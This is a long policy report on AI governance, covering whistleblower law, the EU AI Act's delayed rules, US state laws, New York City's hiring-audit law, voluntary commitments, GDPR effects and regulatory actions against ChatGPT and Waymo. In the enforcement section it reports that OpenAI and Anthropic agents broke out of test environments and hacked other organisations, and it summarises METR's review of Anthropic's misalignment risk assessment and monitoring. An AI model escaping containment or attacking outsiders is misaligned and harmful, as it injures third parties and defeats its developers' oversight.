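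The strongest display of employee power at an AI company was aimed at reinstating a chief executive rather than at resolving an ethical concern. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within days. The threat was credible because almost everyone joined it and had another job to go to. Employees with a safety concern have rarely had that much support or another job waiting.

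Six months later, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team. Criticism of its exit agreements had more effect. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the condition and released most former employees from the promise. That change is likely to last, because the company can't easily bind people again after they have left. But while it lets people criticise OpenAI, it doesn't give them any say in the company's decisions.

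In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, but an internal policy is easier to change than a law.

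Students' beliefs about one another may help explain why collective action is uncommon. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, 43 percent of students thought most graduates would not mind working for a company that harmed people's mental health, but only 26 percent said the same of themselves. People who wrongly believe they are alone in objecting have little reason to circulate a letter. An anonymous staff survey could correct that belief cheaply.

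Giving engineers more power would not always give the public more power. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the wider population. Many citizens want their country's army to have good software, and they did not elect Google's employees to make that decision for them. This objection is weaker when engineers reveal information than when they veto a project, because revealing information lets others decide.

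### Legal protection for whistleblowers

A disclosure can have lasting effects. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of internal documents to American regulators and the press, including company research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. That September, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, and years later it had still not launched one. Lawmakers had already been pressing Facebook to drop the idea, so Haugen's documents were not the only cause.

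In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered reports of violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They need only have had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. People can report inside the company or directly to an authority. The directive protects them for going to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when an official report brought no proper response or the public faces imminent danger.

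The United States has no general federal law protecting AI whistleblowers. Older laws cover particular subjects. For example, an engineer at a listed company is protected when reporting that it deceived its investors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that has been before Congress since May 2025, would protect people who report AI security flaws or dangers to public safety, even if the company has broken no law.

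California has gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, its law on the most advanced AI models has barred their developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update those who use it on the response to their report. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team who finds the same danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

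These laws would therefore help with only some of engineers' concerns. Military work and manipulative advertising were among the most common worries of Widder's respondents, and much of both is legal. The European protection also has a temporary gap, because the AI Act's rules on hiring software only start to apply in December 2027. Before then, an engineer who reports a biased hiring system would have to point to a breach of another law, such as the GDPR.

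Even if engineers have a clear right not to suffer retaliation, the remedy may come too late. An engineer who loses her job can sue, but the case may take years. If she is in the United States on an H-1B visa, she usually has at most 60 days to find a new employer, change her immigration status or leave.

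## Whether AI rules are passed, enforced and obeyed

Laws that protect whistleblowers help most when an engineer can point to a rule that the company has broken. Many AI rules are not yet in force, and some of those in force have had little visible effect.

### A law that changed before it applied

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with its rules applying in stages. The rules for high-risk systems, including the human oversight duties in Article 14, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

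| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
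| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A standard turns a legal phrase such as "effectively overseen" into steps a company can follow, and the Act presumes that a company following an official standard complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these texts in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact points for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

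Starting on time would therefore have left many companies guessing what to do, and some countries with nobody ready to check compliance. But the delay also gives companies more time to put exempt systems on sale. A high-risk system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the amendment makes clear that the exemption covers all later copies of the same model. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the oversight duties. Its maker would have a reason not to improve it, since a significant design change would end the exemption. Most software changes often, so many exemptions may be short, but no court has yet decided what counts as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

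The amendment also weakened the Act's general training duty. Companies that make or use AI systems previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Under the new Article 4, they need only "support the development of AI literacy" and don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The stated reason is the burden on companies, especially small ones. The practical loss may be modest, because the old duty prescribed no course or test, and companies still have a separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems. Still, a bank can now meet Article 4 by giving its loan officers a training course, even if they learn nothing from it.

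Critics disagree about what the episode shows. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone those demands. Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein worry more that the Act will fail to protect people. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarises their argument that the Act is a "rigidity trap" because it took so much political effort to build that adjusting it to new evidence is harder than repealing parts of it. They see more room for learning in the United States, where states regulate one danger at a time and can copy what works elsewhere.

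The amendment only partly supports this argument. Postponing rules did prove easier than redesigning them. But the same law also added the ban on non-consensual sexual images in response to a problem that had grown since 2024, and the law took about eight months from proposal to adoption. The EU can evidently adjust the Act quickly when a harm is concrete and hardly anyone will defend it.

### American states and Congress

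In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors every year. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue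 for a developer subject to the strictest requirements.

Under SB 53, each company writes the plan that the law holds it to. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its plan called for. OpenAI denied this, saying that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model. Whoever was right, a company's lawyers could conclude from the dispute that a vague plan is safer to publish than a precise one.

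New York's RAISE Act became milder after legislators first passed it. The version they passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The agreed changes brought it close to California's law, dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York still goes further than California by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creating a state office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

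Congress or the courts could still override both laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A sweeping override will probably be harder to pass once the new members take their seats in January.

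### Who influences the text

The changes to the AI Act and the RAISE Act both moved toward what much of the industry wanted. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. They got a delay of 16 months for most high-risk systems, 12 months for those built into products, and no delay for general-purpose models.

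The delay that industry had asked for is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the standards really were late. However, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing those standards came from companies and consultancies, so the reason for the delay came from a committee with many industry members. Nobody has shown that the committee was slow on purpose, and technical standards often take years.

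On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the outside evaluators who examine models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

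Two of these terms would suit a developer. If evaluators need no licence, a company can more easily hire a lenient one. The court test puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it. Whichever side has that burden will usually lose when a model might be dangerous in ways nobody can yet demonstrate.

On the other hand, the bill would let the government stop a model altogether, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose that, although it might do so to head off something stricter. Anthropic also knows more about the technology than most legislators, who need outside help with drafting. Because the bill is only a proposal, it shows that Anthropic tried to influence the law, but not that it succeeded. Legislators should worry more that the criticism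 and the promised revision came only after a leak, since most drafts that lobbyists circulate never reach the newspapers.

AI companies do not all lobby for the same thing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes having different AI rules in different states. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Regulatory capture is harder when companies disagree, because each side has a reason to expose the other. It remains possible where they agree, such as in preferring one federal law to fifty state laws.

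### A hiring law with few visible results

Harcourt and colleagues argue that American rules are more concrete and easier to enforce. If so, New York City's Local Law 144 should be a good example, because it covers one use of AI, asks for specific documents and has had penalties since July 2023. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

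The audit compares groups using an impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most selected group. If software advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. Publicity, or a lawsuit under older discrimination law, is supposed to deter employers from doing so.

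*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked whether employers had made these disclosures. A team of 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 percent), which were often hard for an ordinary applicant to find or understand.

The 373 employers that published no audit may still have obeyed the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters have the final say and that it therefore doesn't need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that when an employer publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking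 the law or isn't covered by it. The share of covered employers that published the required audit could be anywhere from 4.6 percent, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100 percent, if only the 18 that published audits did.

Like the GDPR, the city's rules release an organisation from its duties if a human is in the loop, whether or not the human review works.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but these audits probably had better results than the typical one. An employer whose audit produced a ratio of 0.6 would have had good reason to drop the tool, decide that the law did not apply, or withhold the results. Hiring software in New York may be mostly fair by this measure, but the published audits cannot show how much bias exists across the city.

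*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), a later audit by the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about such tools. When the auditors called the city's general helpline with test complaints, staff failed to send 75 percent of the calls to the right place. The department had found one violation among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

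Some of those 17 may have had an innocent explanation, because the auditors, like the students, could not be sure what the law covered. Even so, the gap suggests that the department was missing most of what a careful search would find. Waiting for complaints was also a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants can complain only if they know that software assessed them, and few employers had posted the notices that would tell them.

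The penalties can be substantial. An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so a full year could cost $546,500. If an audit costs $50,000, skipping it saves money only when the chance of paying that maximum is below about 9 percent. The law was weak because of its enforcement, since an employer that knew the department's record could reasonably put the chance far lower.

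Local Law 144 is thus evidence against the claim that concrete local rules are easy to enforce. But it supports another part of Harcourt and colleagues' argument, that small experiments help others learn. Legislators elsewhere can now see the value of writing laws so that outsiders can check who is covered, for instance by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool.

### The first months of European enforcement

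The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before regulators could fine companies for breaching them. South Korea's AI law, which came into force in January 2026, also has a grace period of at least a year before fines, according to an analysis by the research firm Omdia, reported in the Cyprus Mail. The largest fine will be about $20,000, less than many companies would spend on legal advice about the law.

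Europe's powers are much stronger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a large developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces tools for the public to complain and for insiders to report violations confidentially.

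The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to penalise developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By comparison, New York's department had looked at 32 employers under a law in force for more than two years.

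A request for information is still a mild step. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as a "first tool of choice", and began holding them in 2025. These discussions can work well when a company wants to comply and the regulator needs to learn. They also bring the regulator into regular, friendly contact with the companies it must be prepared to fine.

The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office's questions to leading developers cover the security of test environments, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. In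 November the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

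It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, except for testing "in real world conditions". It defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither developer intended its agent to attack strangers. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers who dispute this are right, the Act is weakest during testing before sale, when a developer knows least about a new model and a loss of control may be most likely.

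National authorities will do most of the enforcement against hiring and credit systems, and their late start is a worse sign than anything the AI Office has done. The Commission acknowledges that results will depend on whether member states give these authorities enough staff and money. A country that has barely set up its authority by December 2027 could easily repeat New York's experience.

### Promises without a law

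Before most of these laws existed, governments relied on companies' promises. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

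A company scored zero in this study if it had published nothing that counted, which is another case of null compliance. Silence about security may be sensible, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. A company could instead let an independent auditor inspect its security and publish only the verdict.

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish a policy for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). That is a higher rate than the average in the White House study, but publishing a policy is far easier than carrying it out, and METR's count does not measure whether companies carry out their policies.

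Together, the two results suggest that companies are most likely to keep a promise that is specific, has a deadline and requires only a document. Companies and their critics sometimes disagree about whether a promise was kept. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety document about it. That August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and no court or regulator could settle the dispute.

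Companies can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if competitors continued. This argument is reasonable, and it is also the standard one for a law, which would bind competitors too. The revised policy put more weight on regular public reports about risk.

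Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission, but Meta refused in 2025. The code is too new for anyone to have measured how well its signatories follow it.

### What outsiders can confirm

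Disclosure helps only if somebody can check it. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these, for example how much computation a company used or how a model performed in tests.

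METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows what an expert outsider can establish. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but it based that judgment mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

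The distinction matters because the models are becoming more capable. A new loan officer who may approve only small loans might lose a bank little money, but that record is no reason to raise the limit. METR's agreement applied to the models of July 2026. The case for their successors will have to rest more on safeguards and training, where METR found the evidence weaker.

The review also shows that a public report can leave readers too confident. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and METR, which saw them, concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to these examples, but a company with more to hide could refuse.

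SB 53 would not have required that access. It requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but METR's main criticism was that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support confidence, and a report can have that flaw without containing a false statement.

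## What technology rules have changed in practice

A company can obey a rule without making anyone safer, and a rule that does protect people may cost more than lawmakers expected. To measure either effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without the rule. Governments almost never choose at random which companies must obey a law, so researchers look for a comparison that comes close to random assignment.

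### Estimating an effect without an experiment

The simplest way to measure a rule's effect is to compare the same place before and after the rule begins. Suppose a country requires banks to test their credit software, and over the next year wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 38 per 1,000 applications. The rule may have caused the drop, or credit software may have been improving everywhere.

A neighbouring country without the rule helps to separate these explanations. If wrongful refusals there fell from 48 to 43 over the same year, researchers can subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences:

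effect = (38 − 50) − (43 − 48) = −12 + 5 = −7

The rule seems to have prevented seven wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications. This estimate assumes that without the rule, wrongful refusals would have changed by the same amount in both countries, even if they started at different levels. If they would have fallen by 9 anyway in the first country, because its banks were already replacing old software, the rule prevented only 3. Researchers test the assumption by checking whether the rates in the two countries moved together in earlier years, though that can't prove they would have continued to.

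The estimate can also be too small, because a rule in one country can affect refusals in the other. A bank that operates in both countries may use the newly tested software in both. If the rule reduced refusals equally in both countries, the estimated effect would be zero. If refusals in the neighbouring country would have fallen by only 2 without the rule, the true effect in the first country is 10, not 7.

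### What the GDPR did to tracking and apps

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is probably the best-studied technology rule of recent years. It covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so researchers have struggled to find a place it did not affect.

Most websites pass some of their visitors' data to outside vendors that supply advertising, audience measurement and other services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that the use of such vendors for EU residents fell by 15 percent across more than 27,000 leading websites in the week after the GDPR took effect. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), summarizing this research in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, describe the reduction as temporary.

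Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), Johnson and colleagues estimated that this raised concentration in the vendor market by 17 percent. The usual index of concentration is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. If five vendors have shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the index is 0.32. If every website drops the same small vendor, the others' shares rise to about 56, 22, 11 and 11 percent and the index rises about 20 percent, to 0.38, even though the largest vendor has gained no customers. The index can therefore rise because small companies lost business, without the large ones having grown. That loss may still weaken competition later.

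Janßen and colleagues report much larger effects on phone apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but the number jumped to 600,000 around the time the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

Janßen and colleagues' attempt at a comparison group shows how hard it is to tell what caused this. In the following year, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, as did between 38 and 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Comparing those figures suggests that the law had almost no effect. They conclude instead that it affected developers everywhere, but the figures would look much the same if the law had little to do with the departures.

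A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the apps itself. The company was clearing out old and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten-year history. On a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared. So many developers are unlikely to have given up on the same day. Apple was not doing a similar clear-out, and there was no mass departure of apps from its store.

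Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data, such as a user's location, were about twice as likely to leave the store as other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either the law or Google's removals could explain this pattern. Their survey of 650 German developers is better evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. This suggests the law drove some apps away, though probably far fewer than a third of the store.

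The evidence on new apps is stronger because their number had also halved in Apple's store by late 2018, which a clear-out of Google's store can't explain. But the number of new Android apps kept falling, from about 100,000 a quarter after the law took effect to about 60,000 in 2020, so something besides the GDPR, such as an increasingly crowded market, may have contributed.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of use, so most people would not have missed them. The larger loss, if there was one, comes from useful apps that nobody launched. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would get 32 percent less benefit from apps. They used an economic model and attributed the whole fall in new apps to the GDPR. In the main version of the model, they also assumed that the missing apps would have been as useful, on average, as the ones that appeared. This assumption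 has some support, because use of the smaller post-GDPR generations of apps fell almost as much as their number. The estimate does not include any gains in privacy.

Janßen and colleagues did find some sign of a gain. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent before the law to about 44 percent afterwards. They estimated the fall at 6.5 percentage points after adjusting for the age of the apps, but at 2.3 points once they allowed for the decline already under way.

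| Effect of the GDPR | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Websites' use of outside vendors | 15% lower in the first week | Measured, but temporary |
| Concentration among vendors | 17% higher | Measured |
| Apps leaving the Play Store | About a third of all apps | Measured, but Google's clear-out may explain much of it |
| New apps | 47% fewer | Measured, without an unaffected comparison group |
| New apps asking for sensitive data | 2 to 7 points lower | Measured, partly an earlier trend |
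| Consumers' benefit from apps | 32% lower | Modelled |
| Harm from misuse of personal data | Unknown | Not measured |

The last row covers the harm the law is meant to prevent. Researchers can count apps far more easily than they can count people whom a stalker did not find, so a privacy law's drawbacks tend to look more certain than its benefits.

### AI models that reached Europe late

Data protection law has also affected where companies release AI models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that, compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The total is 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. GovAI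 tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The other three have no clear main cause.

Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force only for the last ten months the dataset covers, and regulators could not yet enforce them, so the finding is weak evidence about the Act's future effect.

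The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the UK had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to language models. If that is right, regulators could shorten some delays by giving clear guidance sooner, without weakening anyone's rights.

The researchers relied on public sources, often a company's own explanation, and a company that isn't ready to release a product may prefer to blame EU rules. The companies also behaved differently under the same law. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four. Differences in products may explain some of this, because image, audio and video features seem to face greater legal obstacles than text.

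Whether a delayed release harms users depends on what happens during the delay. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world, people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans to use it on the web, although European developers could build it into their own software immediately. Europeans who wanted its help with their work lost out during the wait, but they may also have benefited if Anthropic used the time to improve how it handled their data or if American users found faults first. GovAI measured the wait but not what companies changed before the late releases, so its dataset can't show whether Europeans were better or worse off.

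Delaying a model's release in Europe is poor protection against the most serious misuse. If the model could help plan an attack, a criminal could use it in a country where it was already available, and the attack could still take place in Europe.

Delays have become less common, and GovAI found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier for Europeans, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models.

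### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Regulators have seldom changed an AI product as quickly as Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, changed ChatGPT in 2023. At the end of March, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that before ChatGPT returned, OpenAI added an age check to exclude children under 13 and gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

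The suspension came without warning and affected only one country, so economists used it to estimate ChatGPT's value. Three of their papers examine programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky published first results within weeks in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), then replaced them with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) looks at a longer period.

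| Study | Compared with | Period | Result of the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Programmers in Austria and France | First two working days | New software releases about 50% less likely, other measures unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Programmers in Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | Less experienced programmers did more and better work, no general effect on experienced ones |
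| Bonabi and colleagues | Programmers in France and Portugal | Sixteen weeks, including the four-week suspension | Productivity 6.4% lower, with the largest loss among novices |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Similar companies elsewhere in Europe | Four weeks | Companies most exposed to AI lost about 9% of their value |

The 50 percent fall in releases is the most dramatic result and also the least reliable. A release is a finished version of a program that others can install, and on a typical day only 2.4 percent of the programmers in the first study published one. The fall was a drop of 1.2 percentage points over two days, among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Those users' total activity did not change significantly.

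The later papers disagree about novices. Their results could both be correct if beginners worked better for a few days without ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were poor at spotting, and then did worse over the following weeks because they couldn't ask it for help. Nobody has tested this explanation, and one of the results may be wrong. All the studies are also limited because only Italy had a suspension. Anything else that happened only there that month would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT, even with many thousands of programmers in the data.

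Italians could also get around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that interest in tools that disguise a user's location increased, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, another AI assistant. The studies therefore measure the effect of making one product harder to reach, which is probably smaller than the effect of a complete ban.

The 9 percent loss in company value is the gap between companies with more exposure to AI and those with less. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole. None of the four papers estimated what Italians gained in privacy.

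The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million more than a year and a half after the suspension. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final penalty of its kind in Europe. The suspension had given OpenAI an immediate reason to change its product, because its service was unavailable in Italy until it did.

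### A permit that a regulator can narrow

Licensing routinely gives a regulator this kind of leverage. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars. On 5 November 2026, three cars belonging to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

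The DMV acted within six days, without first having to win a court case. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must now show that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to prove the danger.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that, before the new rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a self-driving car company's whole permit. In August 2023, after cars from the company Cruise had blocked emergency workers and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked the person into its path. The DMV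 then revoked Cruise's permit, amid claims that the company had hidden part of the crash video, and Cruise never regained it. Under the new rules, the DMV can limit a company's roads, hours or number of cars without suspending or revoking its permit.

The DMV responded quickly to the November incidents, but the problem was not new. Waymo had suspended freeway rides earlier in the year and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. After Waymo resumed the rides, its cars entered construction zones again.

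It's less clear that the restriction makes people safer. Waymo calculates that its cars have been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles. If the same advantage holds on freeways, and passengers now ride with human drivers instead, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents. But Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so its overall record may not reflect how safe its cars are on freeways. A low average crash rate could also hide a higher risk to some people, such as road workers in closed lanes.

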